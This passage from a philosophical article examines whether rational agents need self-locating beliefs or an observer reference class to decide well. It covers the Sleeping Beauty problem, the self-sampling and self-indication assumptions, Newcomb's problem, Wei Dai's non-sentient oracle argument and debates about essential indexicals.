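# Do decision-theoretic agents need self-locating beliefs or an observer reference class?

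## Self-locating belief, reference classes and decision theory: the background

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. Much of the modern discussion goes back to 1979 papers by the philosophers David Lewis and John Perry. Since about 2000, a good part of it has been about probabilities, such as how confident a person should be that she is one individual rather than another, or that today is Monday. On some answers, she should treat herself as a random member of a class of observers, called her reference class. Whether an agent needs self-locating beliefs or a reference class to choose well is a question for decision theory, the study of rational choice.

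Suppose a firm runs copies of the same program at two depots, one in the north and one in the south. Both copies receive the same message, which doesn't identify the depot, and each has to answer "ship" or "hold". Shipping from the north earns the firm $10,000, shipping from the south loses it $4,000, and holding changes nothing. Because the copies have the same code and input, they will give the same answer. The program could assign a probability of 1/2 to being at each depot and average the results of shipping, which gives an expected gain of $3,000. Or it could take into account that both depots will receive whatever answer it computes and add the results, which gives a total gain of $6,000. Either way the program should ship, but the second calculation uses no belief about which copy is doing the calculating.

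In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, a message to an internet mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2001) argued that people need only the second kind of calculation. "Anthropic" reasoning here means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a certain situation. Dai imagined a machine without experiences, which most proposals would leave out of the reference class, and held that people could choose by the same procedure as the machine. This looks easy in the depot example because there are two copies whatever happens. It is harder when the number of copies depends on what the agent is unsure about, and most of the literature is about such cases.

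### Uncertainty about the world and about one's place in it

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The usual model spreads credence over possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. Someone with a credence of 1/2 that a coin lands heads puts half of their total credence on worlds where it does.

This leaves out uncertainty about one's own location in space or time. *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* (Milano, 2018) describes a sailor, Tom, who has a detailed digital map of the region but can't locate himself on it because his positioning system broke in a storm. In another example, Ann wore her watch in the shower and the display has fogged over. She knows which times the watch will show and in what order, but not which time it shows now. Tom and Ann may also be ignorant of many other facts, so one might suspect that enough further information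 about the world would resolve their uncertainty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a case Lewis devised to block that suspicion. Two gods inhabit the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis argued that the gods have no more facts about the world to learn, yet each would still learn something by finding out which god he is.

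Lewis's remedy was to replace worlds with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a marked individual and a marked time. Each god then divides his credence between two centred worlds that share the same possible world. Credence divided among positions within one world is called pure self-locating credence. Ordinary beliefs fit the same scheme. The belief that the coin landed heads corresponds to all the centred worlds in which it did, whichever individual and time are marked.

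Lewis thought that decision theory would change "very little" as a result, since agents could assign probabilities and values to centred worlds exactly as before. This proved optimistic because of conditionalization, the standard rule for changing credences. An agent who follows this rule and learns something adopts the credences she previously held conditional on its being true, so once she is certain of something, she stays certain of it. A professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon would therefore have to remain certain of it at noon, and would miss a meeting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now generally agree that the rule must be amended or supplemented, but not on how. Milano is more conservative and argues that a natural extension of conditionalization to centred worlds keeps the essentials of the old theory.

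### The Sleeping Beauty problem

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which combines uncertainty about the world with uncertainty about one's place in it. Elga (2000) brought it to wide attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. The name comes from Robert Stalnaker, who knew of similar examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In the usual version, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. The problem is to determine what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

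Two quick arguments give different answers. On Sunday her credence in heads was 1/2, and she already knew that she would wake at least once, so she has learned nothing that bears on the coin and her credence should still be 1/2. But if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of all wakings would follow heads, which suggests that her credence should be 1/3. Halfers defend the first answer and thirders the second. The frequencies do not settle the matter, because heads would also come up in about half of the experiments, and the dispute is partly about whether to count experiments or wakings.

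Elga argued for 1/3 without appealing to long runs or bets. Beauty might be in one of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should regard Monday and Tuesday as equally likely, because the two wakings feel the same and the same facts about the world hold in both. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers need the coin only to decide about Tuesday, so they could toss it on Monday night, and the timing of the toss should not affect what she believes. Her credence in heads would then be her credence that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads. Monday after heads is therefore as likely as Monday after tails, so all three situations have credence 1/3.

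Elga pointed out that this conclusion is odd because Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will drop from 1/2 to 1/3 by Monday, although she will receive no new information about the world and the drug will not yet have affected her. Elga's explanation is that on Monday, unlike on Sunday, she counts her own position in time as relevant to whether the coin lands heads. Halfers tend to regard this drop as a reason to reject the 1/3 answer.

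*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines two general rules that reproduce the two answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a reasoner gives each possible world the probability that an outsider would, and then treats itself as a random draw from the observers who actually exist in that world and belong to its reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a reasoner treats itself as a random draw from all the observers that, for all it knows, might exist.

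For Beauty, Armstrong takes the reference class to be all the Beauties who wake in the experiment. Under SSA, heads and tails each keep probability 1/2. Heads leads only to a Monday waking, so Monday and heads together get the full 1/2. Tails leads to two wakings, which get 1/4 each. Her credence that it is Monday is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Under SIA, the three possible wakings get equal weight, because an outsider would give each a probability of 1/2 of occurring. Each waking therefore gets 1/3, so her credence in heads is 1/3 and her credence that it is Monday is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

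| Credence on waking | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tuesday, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| It is Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, once she learns that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The fractions depend on the set-up. If tails led to four wakings, SIA would give heads a probability of 1/5, while SSA would still give it 1/2. If tails led to a million wakings, someone using SIA would wake almost certain of tails. Conitzer (2015) points out in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that "halfer" and "thirder" refer to methods of calculation rather than particular numbers.

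The last row of the table shows a problem for SSA. If Beauty learns that it is Monday and the coin has not yet been tossed, she must think that a fair coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Double halfers want to answer 1/2 both before and after she learns the day, but to do so they have to change what it means to condition on "it is Monday". Thirders face a different problem when they extend their method to cosmology. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, notes that the method, with some plausible additions, makes one certain that the universe is infinite before making any observations. Barlow also cites a review by Peter Winkler that suggests most philosophers are thirders, although the published literature does not reflect this.

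Barlow's own contribution is to show, using ordinary probability theory, which assumptions conflict. An outsider who watches the experiment needs only two possibilities, heads and tails. No event in that space has probability 1/3, and "it is Monday" is not an event in it, since the outsider lives through both days. Beauty needs a larger space, in which each possibility pairs a coin result with a day, and the outsider's probabilities do not determine hers. Barlow therefore looks for conditions that Beauty's probabilities should meet. She should rule out what cannot happen. Within any one world, she should be indifferent between the places she might occupy. Her credence in heads should match the coin's objective probability, given that somebody wakes at all. And if an outsider telephones on a particular day and she answers, the two have the same information and should agree about the coin.

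No assignment of probabilities meets all of these conditions unless the number of wakings is fixed in advance. If we drop the requirement to match the coin's objective probability, exactly one assignment remains for Sleeping Beauty, the thirder's. If we keep it, we get the halfer's figures, but then Beauty and the caller disagree. On Monday the caller gives heads a probability of 1/2 and Beauty gives it 2/3, although they have the same information. This seems a better way to state the dispute than as a contest between the two quick arguments, because it shows what each side has to give up.

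In a variant known as the incubator, a machine tosses a coin and creates one person after heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms after tails. Nobody is put to sleep or forgets anything. Rooms replace days in the calculations, which again give heads a credence of 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA. The halfer's quick argument relied on the credence Beauty had on Sunday, before the experiment, but a person created by the incubator had no earlier credence and no chance to plan what she would do. Barlow adds that artificial intelligences able to reason about probability as well as the ablest humans could take part in such an experiment, with identical copies in virtual cells, and that this would avoid some quibbles about drugs and memory.

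### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

A credence does not say what to do. For that, decision theorists use expected utility. List the states that the world might be in, multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, and add up the products:

EU(act) = sum over states of P(state if act) × value(act and state)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Decision theorists agree on this, but they disagree about cases where an act is a sign of a good state without helping to produce it.

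In evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent evaluates an act using the probability of each state given that the agent performs the act. The best act is the one that would be the best news. In causal decision theory (CDT), only the act's influence counts, so the best act is the one with the best expected effects. The two theories recommend different acts in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

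Suppose the predictor is right 99 times out of 100. For an evidential decision theorist, one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one. A causal decision theorist reasons that the money is already either in the box or not. Whatever probability p she gives to its being there, one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and two are worth exactly $1,000 more, so she takes both. Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so end up richer, and defenders of taking two answer that the set-up rewards irrationality.

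Copies of an agent raise the same problem without a predictor. Two psychological twins, isolated from each other, must each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. One twin's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other cooperates but has no effect on whether the other does, so each should cooperate according to EDT but not according to CDT. Beauty's Monday and Tuesday selves are in much the same position. Armstrong points out that her credences alone don't determine what she does, because she must also decide whether to take into account that her other waking self will choose as she does. Her credences also can't be inferred from her choices, since an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally acts just like a causal decision theorist who uses SIA.

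One can evaluate an act at the moment of choice, given everything one has observed, or evaluate a policy (a rule for what to do after each possible observation) before observing anything. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected value before any observation. The two evaluations can lead to different conclusions in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist may accept that anyone who expects to meet the predictor should develop a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking both is rational once the prediction is made.

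Conitzer gives an example of the same gap that involves memory loss but no coin or predictor. Beauty wakes on exactly three days, cannot tell them apart, and presses Left or Right each time. At the end she receives $200 if she never pressed Right, $300 if she pressed it once, nothing if she pressed it twice, and $100 if she pressed it three times. Always pressing Left therefore earns $200, while always pressing Right earns $100. But at any one waking, if she assumes that her other two choices match each other, pressing Right is better. If both are Left, it brings $300 instead of $200, and if both are Right, it brings $100 instead of nothing. As a causal decision theorist she should therefore press Right at every waking, which leaves her with $100.

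Her self-locating credences here are an undisputed 1/3 for each day, and they don't affect the calculation because the payment rule is the same for each day. The loss comes from assessing each act separately when the payment depends on all three together. An evidential decision theorist would press Left. Conitzer is unwilling to give up CDT for this reason and concludes, more cautiously, that poor earnings are weak evidence of wrong credences.

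### Experience, self-representation, location and class membership

The machine in Dai's example has no experiences, but this doesn't imply that it lacks a conception of itself or beliefs about where it is.

A system has experiences if there is something it feels like to be that system. It represents itself if some part of its model of the world stands for the system itself. The machine in Dai's message has no experiences by stipulation, but it has to represent itself, because it searches simulated worlds for instances of its own program and needs some description of that program to recognise them. The depot program needs only the information that both depots will receive the same answer, which its designers could supply.

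An agent's credences about its location are distinct from both its experiences and its model of itself. The navigation computer on a ship like Tom's might hold a probability for every position on the map, though few people would credit it with experiences. It is debatable whether those probabilities amount to beliefs about the computer itself or only about the ship. It also seems possible for a program that adds up the results at both depots to have a detailed model of its own code and of both copies without assigning any probability to being the northern one.

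Whether an agent belongs to a reference class depends on the rule somebody uses to assign credences, not on the agent's abilities, and a person can belong to the class without having heard of it. Armstrong stipulates who belongs in the Sleeping Beauty case, but philosophers disagree about membership in less tidy cases. An agent can also form a credence about its location without using a reference class. Ann, whose watch is fogged, may think it is probably about seven simply because she usually showers at that hour. A reasoner who uses SIA can largely ignore the question of who belongs, since by Armstrong's account SIA gives the same result for every reference class wide enough to include all the situations the reasoner might be in.

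Sleeping Beauty has experiences, a conception of herself and credences about what day it is, and she belongs to Armstrong's reference class. We therefore cannot tell from her case which of these her decision depends on. The machine Dai describes has only a representation of itself.

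## The argument from a non-sentient oracle

Dai sent the 2001 message to a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. In the announcement of that list, *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (1998), Dai had suggested discussing, among other things, what prior probabilities are reasonable for the universe one is in. If all possible universes exist, a theory of everything has to cover all of them, and many will contain a person with your exact memories who sees exactly what you see. The theory alone then doesn't tell you what to expect next. You would also have to work out which of these people you are likely to be, and SSA needs a reference class for that. Dai considered the choice of class a serious problem and proposed a way to use such a theory without solving it. The argument runs as follows:

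1. Most proposals for the reference class leave out beings that have no experiences.
2. Such a being could still use a theory of everything to choose well.
3. People can follow the same procedure.
4. Choosing well therefore requires no anthropic reasoning.

The first premise is open to doubt. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, excludes rocks from the reference class because a rock can neither bet nor be mistaken, and because nobody could be unsure whether he is a man in one room or a rock in the next. Dai's machine answers questions, so it can be mistaken, and its answers are a kind of bet. Bostrom lists superintelligent computers among the borderline cases. *Antropocentric Bias*, a paper critical of modern anthropic reasoning, holds that defenders of such reasoning must either treat observers as metaphysically special or admit that they have no reason to favour one physical pattern over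 another. But Dai's argument doesn't depend much on this dispute, because the machine's procedure never uses a reference class and so gives the same answer whether or not the machine belongs to one.

### The oracle's procedure

Dai's machine is an oracle that answers questions people send it. It picks its answers to further some goal, such as maximising a given definition of social welfare. It works in three steps.

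1. It simulates all possible worlds and searches them for instances of itself that are considering the same question. It ignores instances with negligible measure, which is roughly the share of reality that something takes up.
2. For each possible answer, it estimates what would happen across all the worlds if every one of these instances gave that answer.
3. It gives the answer whose overall consequences have the highest value.

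If the value of the whole is a weighted sum over worlds, we can write the second and third steps as a formula to maximise:

V(answer) = sum over worlds of weight(world) × value(world if all its instances give that answer)

The formula has a weight for each world but no term for the probability of being a particular instance. Dai later developed this idea into updateless decision theory.

Suppose there are only two worlds, and the oracle has to recommend policy A or policy B to whoever is asking.

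| | Weight | Instances | Value of each A | Value of each B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| World 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Suppose first that the three instances in world 2 advise three different towns, and that each town does what its oracle recommends. Then every answer takes effect:

- A is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 × 2 = 8.4.
- B is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 × 7 = 10.8.

The oracle should answer B. Now suppose that the three instances in world 2 run on three computers in the same town hall, and that officials read the output of only one:

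- A is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.
- B is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.2.

Now the oracle should answer A, although neither the weights nor the number of instances has changed. The extra instances count only if their answers take effect. With these figures, B becomes the better answer once two of the answers in world 2 take effect.

A reasoner who uses SIA can get the same results, but has to do more work. She gives each instance a credence in proportion to the weight of its world, so her credence in world 2 is 1.2/1.8 = 2/3. If she considers only the effects of her own answer in the three-towns case, A is worth 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 2 = 4.67 and B is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 7 = 6. In the town-hall case, if she is in world 2, there is only a 1/3 chance that officials read her computer, so A is worth 3.78 and B is worth 2.89. All four figures are the oracle's divided by 1.8, so the ranking in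 each case is the same.

Dai applied the same reasoning on a much larger scale in *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* (2009). Suppose two physical theories start out equally likely, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A reasoner who uses SIA becomes almost certain of the theory with more observers. Dai's approach keeps the weights equal, but a decision has about a trillion times the consequences if the theory with more observers is true, because about a trillion times as many instances make it.

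### Goals, weights and simulated minds

Among other objections in Dai's thread, the physicist Jacques Mallah argued that any reasonable goal depends on how many conscious thoughts there are and what they are like. He asked what else "social welfare" could mean. If he is right, anyone who wants to avoid saying which things are observers still has to say which things are conscious, because otherwise the oracle couldn't evaluate outcomes.

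Dai replied that one can care about any property of "the entire structure of computation". An agent might make no distinction between conscious and unconscious computations. It might also value thoughts inside an emulated world less than thoughts in its own world, a distinction that counting conscious thoughts cannot capture. Dai considered such goals reasonable unless they are ill-defined, self-defeating or contradictory.

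This answers the claim about all reasonable goals, but most people care about conscious beings, and for them the problem of identifying consciousness remains. Mallah raised this point separately, and Dai did not answer it in the thread. But this problem does not make a reference class necessary, because an oracle that maximises human happiness must recognise happy humans but doesn't need to suppose that it might be one of them.

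Mallah also objected that Dai had not got rid of probabilities. To bet on a coin, he argued, one needs to know whether thoughts of the type "I saw heads" or "I saw tails" have greater measure. Dividing the measure of one type by the total gives what he called an effective probability, which is used in roughly the same way as probability in decision theory. Dai quoted this passage in his reply but did not address it.

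I think Mallah is right about part of this.

The oracle in the example needs the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which are ordinary probabilities for someone who believes that only one world is real. A person who bets on a coin still needs to know whether it is fair, so Dai went too far in saying there is no need to ask how probable heads is. But Mallah's effective probability is different from these weights. If each instance has equal measure within its world, world 2 has an effective probability of 2/3, the same as under SIA, but a weight of 0.4. The oracle uses the weight and never has to calculate the effective probability.

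What the weights mean is a further question. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considered four answers:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each.

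In each case, the starting weights seem arbitrary. Dai leaned towards the last, because people may have arbitrary values. A commenter asked why one shouldn't then care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied by asking whether someone who learned that all possible worlds are real would start spending all their money on lottery tickets. If not, they already care about the worlds where the tickets lose. On this reading the weights are not probabilities under another name, but the reader has to accept that all possible worlds are real, which is a lot to assume just to avoid the word "probability".

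Mallah's third worry was that if the simulations are too perfect, they will contain conscious thoughts of their own, so a person who only wants to know whether to buy one can of vegetables or two might bring a peculiar multiverse into existence. Dai answered that the oracle was only an illustration, and that its designers could program it to leave such thoughts out of its value function. This would stop the simulated minds from affecting the oracle's answers, but it wouldn't stop them from existing or suffering. The objection is a good reason not to build the oracle, but it doesn't show that the procedure gives bad answers.

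Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, raised a similar worry in *Nonsentient Optimizers* (2008), which discusses why and how to build AI that is knowably not conscious. He worried that an AI's models of people might themselves be people, trapped inside it. To prevent this, designers would need a way to tell that something is definitely not a person. They might also want to ensure that the AI itself is not a person, which would simplify many ethical issues. Yudkowsky therefore treats a powerful optimiser without experiences as a worthwhile goal, but this does not show that one is possible.

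Dai doesn't show this either, but the oracle only searches, predicts and compares, and none of these steps is described in terms of experience. If any system able to do this well had to be sentient, Dai would lose the example, but the calculation would still contain no credence about which instance is performing it.

### From the oracle to people

To apply the procedure to people, Dai considered a bet on a coin that has already been tossed. The coin landed heads in some worlds and tails in others. Both kinds of world contain instances of you, and you cannot tell from the inside which instance you are. You can choose by working out what would happen if all the instances made the same choice. However, the oracle's instances all serve one goal, while people often want things for themselves.

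Two weeks later Dai described a case in which anthropic reasoning seems to leave people worse off. Mallah (2001) quotes and answers it in *Re: another anthropic reasoning*. Alice and Bob have temporary amnesia and are in identical virtual environments. Anyone who presses button 1 loses $9. Button 2 wins $10 for Alice but loses $10 for Bob. If each thinks they are equally likely to be Alice or Bob, button 2 has an expected value of zero, so both press it.

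Now suppose that Bob's mind runs on hardware that gives it 99 times the measure of Alice's. If they reason anthropically, each is 99% sure of being Bob, so button 2 has an expected value of 0.01 × $10 − 0.99 × $10 = −$9.80, and both press button 1. In a second round, the experimenters swap both the hardware and the payoffs, and both press button 1 again. Each has lost $18, but both would have broken even if they had pressed button 2 both times. An oracle that aimed to maximize Alice and Bob's total money would have pressed button 2 in both rounds.

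Mallah saw no paradox. He argued that Alice and Bob would press button 2 if they knew about the second round and valued each other's money equally. If they are selfish, they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and two people with intact memories and equal measure could do just as badly. Each might prefer a small loss to a larger one that would benefit the other person by the same amount. This seems right. The two ways of reasoning can lead to different buttons, but we can't say which choice is better until we know what Alice and Bob want.

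Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, argued that SSA can't be a general principle because it forces a person to value what happens to each copy separately. Someone might prefer two copies to have different pleasant experiences, even if one is slightly less pleasant, rather than both have the better one. The programmer Hal Finney objected that copies who never interact are like people in separate universes, so the values of their experiences should add up. Dai saw no reason why a rational person couldn't value variety among copies. The oracle's procedure can accommodate either view, since the value of a world need not be the sum of what each instance gets.

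Less than two weeks later, Dai withdrew the attack on SSA. In a follow-up message, Dai (2002) gave a simpler case. Two copies, A and B, each choose option 1 or 2 without knowing which copy they are, and the original person gets the prizes:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A wins | a good television | a worse television |
| Copy B wins | a stereo | a good television |

The person likes either television better than the stereo, but would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. If a copy uses SSA and considers only the prize it might win, option 2 seems better. Dai originally made this mistake. If a copy values the whole set of prizes and expects the other copy to choose option 1, it does better by choosing option 1 too. SSA therefore allows the right choice once the copies also apply game theory, and they can coordinate on it in advance. This doesn't show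 that they need SSA, since someone who considers both copies at once reaches the same answer more directly.

But Dai now thought that considering all copies at once fails when they have different interests. In the "Amnesiac Prisoner's Dilemma", two players have forgotten which of them they are. If both cooperate, each gets one year in prison, and if both defect, each gets five. If only one defects, the defector gets three months and the other gets ten years. A player who considers herself to be both people will cooperate. But if she cares only about her own sentence and expects the other player to cooperate, she gets three months instead of a year by defecting, whichever player she is. Dai found it intuitive that she should defect.

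Whether she should depends partly on whether the two choices are linked. If the players are certain to choose alike, the only possible outcomes are one year each and five years each, and an evidential decision theorist would cooperate even if she were selfish. If they can choose differently, step 2 of the oracle's procedure involves a situation that may not arise. The third premise is therefore safest for people who share a goal and make linked choices. Brian Tomasik went further in a 2015 update to *Anthropics without Reference Classes* and proposed thinking of oneself as the collection of all one's copies, which he thought would essentially eliminate ordinary anthropic reasoning.

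### Finding out and deciding

Mallah's remaining objection in the 2001 thread was that decision theory is for maximising utility, while anthropic reasoning is for finding things out. He gave an example that partly supports Dai. If choosing A would make him more likely to think about anthropic reasoning later, that might affect his guess about how likely he is to choose A, but it shouldn't affect the choice unless he particularly likes or dislikes thinking about the subject.

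Dai replied that anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory, because otherwise nothing would constrain how one reasons. If a belief has no effect on your actions, "you might as well believe anything". This claim is much stronger than the one in the message's title, because people could choose well without anthropic reasoning even if it were a legitimate way to find things out.

The stronger claim has some merit. A bet tests a credence only in combination with a rule for choosing, so Beauty's choices don't reveal her credences, as Armstrong pointed out.

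Cosmology is a harder test. *Anthropic Bias* compares two theories about the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. The first puts it at about 2.7 kelvin, which is what astronomers measure, and the second at 3.1. In a large enough universe, somebody will get a reading of 2.7 even if the second theory is true, because of an illusion or a local fluctuation, so the fact that somebody got this reading hardly favours either theory. Bostrom argues that we can explain why our measurement supports the first theory only if we reason as though we were random observers, since a far larger fraction of observers would get 2.7 if that theory were true. Whether the measurement supports the first theory matters even when nobody has a decision to make.

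Dai could answer that the oracle would act as if it had learned the temperature. Suppose the two theories have equal weight, and that a million instances get the 2.7 reading if the first theory is true but only one does if the second is. Each instance that acts on the first theory gains 1 if that theory is true and loses 1 if it is false. If the goal is the total gain, acting on the first theory is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1 = 499,999.5, so the oracle acts on it. If the goal is instead the average gain in each world among instances with that reading, acting on the first theory is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, and the oracle is indifferent.

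Few astronomers would accept that the strength of their evidence depends on whether they care about totals or averages. Averaging over all instances, whatever their reading, would restore the usual result, but it requires deciding which instances to include, which is very like choosing a reference class.

A self-locating belief can also have no effect on a choice. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), a later discussion with Dai, Finney considered a case with 91 different people in one group and a single person in the other. He found it compelling to believe that one is in the larger group, but expected that people would ignore this when choosing and do what was best for their survivors. If he is right, some standard seems to apply to the belief even though it makes no difference to the choice.

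David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) is a recent version of Dai's position. When asked for a probability in a puzzle about anthropics or simulations, Matolcsi asks what bet or action is at stake. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, suppose Beauty bets at every waking, winning $2 if the coin landed heads and losing $1 if it landed tails. Because she wakes twice on tails, she loses $2 in total, so she breaks even on average and her betting odds imply a probability of 1/3 for heads.

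Matolcsi then replaces the money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty can choose to get a piece if the coin landed heads, or to get one with an independent chance p. Her probability for heads is the value of p that makes her indifferent. If eating two identical pieces and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, p is again 1/3. If it is no better than eating one, she only cares about the chance of getting at least one piece, and the condition becomes:

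1/2 = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

This gives p ≈ 0.382. For views in between, p lies between the two figures. Matolcsi concludes that probability is not a useful concept for such questions. One could equally conclude that these bets don't measure how likely heads is, because they also depend on how much Beauty values a repeated experience. A commenter on Matolcsi's post made the related objection that people should have good reasons for betting as they do, and that expecting better consequences from a bet is such a reason. If so, probability can't be just betting odds.

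## Whether acting requires self-awareness or first-person belief

Dai's oracle gives its answers without any belief about which instance it is. Many philosophers would doubt that an agent can work this way, because they think action depends on beliefs one would express with the word "I". If they are right, either the oracle has such beliefs or it does not really act.

### The shopper and the gods

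The best-known example comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but Perry couldn't find the shopper. Then he realised that the sugar was coming from his own cart, and he stopped to deal with the sack.

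John Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He would express his new belief by saying "I am making a mess". "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who says it, or on where or when it is said, as with "here" and "now". Perry calls it essential because we can't explain why he stopped if we replace "I" with a name or description. The belief that John Perry was making a mess would have made him look in his cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, he would have looked on learning that de Gaulle was making a mess.

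A belief about the right person isn't enough either. Suppose Perry had seen himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle without realising who it was. He could have pointed at the reflection and said, truly, "He is making a mess", and then walked faster to catch up with him.

Perry gives similar examples for time and place. A professor knows his meeting starts at noon and wants to be there on time, but he stays in his office until he realises it is noon now. Two lost campers might agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

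Perry used these cases against the theory that a belief is a relation between a person and a proposition that is true or false for everyone. He proposed distinguishing what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, so we can expect them all to look in their carts, but each has a belief about a different person. This claim is about how to explain some actions and doesn't imply that every action requires a first-person belief. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he intended in 1979.

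Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that some knowledge is not about what the world is like. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world, though neither knows which god he is. On Lewis's account, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Even believing an ordinary fact means ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world where it holds. Although the example of the gods is not about action, it may count against the idea that action requires self-location, since one god throws down manna and the other thunderbolts, and neither knows which he is throwing.

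Another of Lewis's examples does involve a decision. Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in a library. He has worked out that he is either on the sixth floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a low floor of the Widener Library, where the way out is up. He also knows that each place has a lost amnesiac in it.

| What the two amnesiacs do | If Lingens is the one at Stanford | If Lingens is the one at Widener |
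|---|---|---|
| Both go down | Good | Bad |
| Stanford down, Widener up | Good | Good |
| Stanford up, Widener down | Bad | Bad |
| Both go up | Bad | Good |

The case has eight possibilities but only four kinds of world. If both amnesiacs go down, a complete description of the world doesn't settle whether things have gone well for Lingens. Lewis argues that Lingens's beliefs and desires must therefore distinguish between positions within a world.

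This depends partly on what Lingens wants. If he only wanted as many amnesiacs as possible to get out, each row would have the same value in both columns. He might still need a belief about where he is to predict what going down would achieve. But if the two amnesiacs were certain to choose alike, he wouldn't need that belief either, because exactly one of them would get out whichever way they went.

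### What the examples show about "I"

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, defend the claim of their earlier book *The Inessential Indexical* that action does not require indexical beliefs. The book rewrites Perry's story so that a shopper is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman. When the shopper realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops looking and tells Superman to clean up. His behaviour changes much as Perry's did, but he has learned nothing about himself.

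Both stories are possible because someone can believe something about a person under one description and not under another. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, *The Inessential Indexical* argues that Perry showed only that an explanation of an action may stop being true if we replace an indexical with another expression. In *De Se Attitudes and Action*, Ninan (2019) holds that first-person beliefs raise a special problem, but agrees that the shopper example doesn't reveal it.

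Cappelen and Dever also argue that we can explain actions completely without mentioning first-person beliefs. Suppose someone is about to shoot François, and he ducks under a table. They would explain this as follows:

- François believes that someone is about to shoot François.
- He wants François to avoid the bullet.
- He believes that François will avoid it if François ducks.

Anais, who is standing nearby, may have the same beliefs and desire as François, yet she runs for help. On Cappelen and Dever's Action Inventory Model, an intention leads to action only if it matches something the agent can do. François can perform the action "François ducks" and Anais can't, so the model explains why they act differently without giving François the belief "I am François". Some actions can be explained by beliefs that aren't about the agent at all. For example, Herman closes the door because he believes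 that Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if it is closed.

Ninan responds with a case in which nobody is confused about who is who. A bear is chasing Al. Al and Betty both know this, and both want the bear to leave. Al believes what he would express by saying "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave". We can predict that he will be motivated to roll up, even if we know nothing else about him, so we must be relying on a generalisation about anyone with that belief and desire. Suppose Al believes a proposition that is true or false for everyone, and that Betty can believe it too. If she does, the same generalisation implies that she will also be motivated to roll up in a ball, but the sensible thing for her to do is get help.

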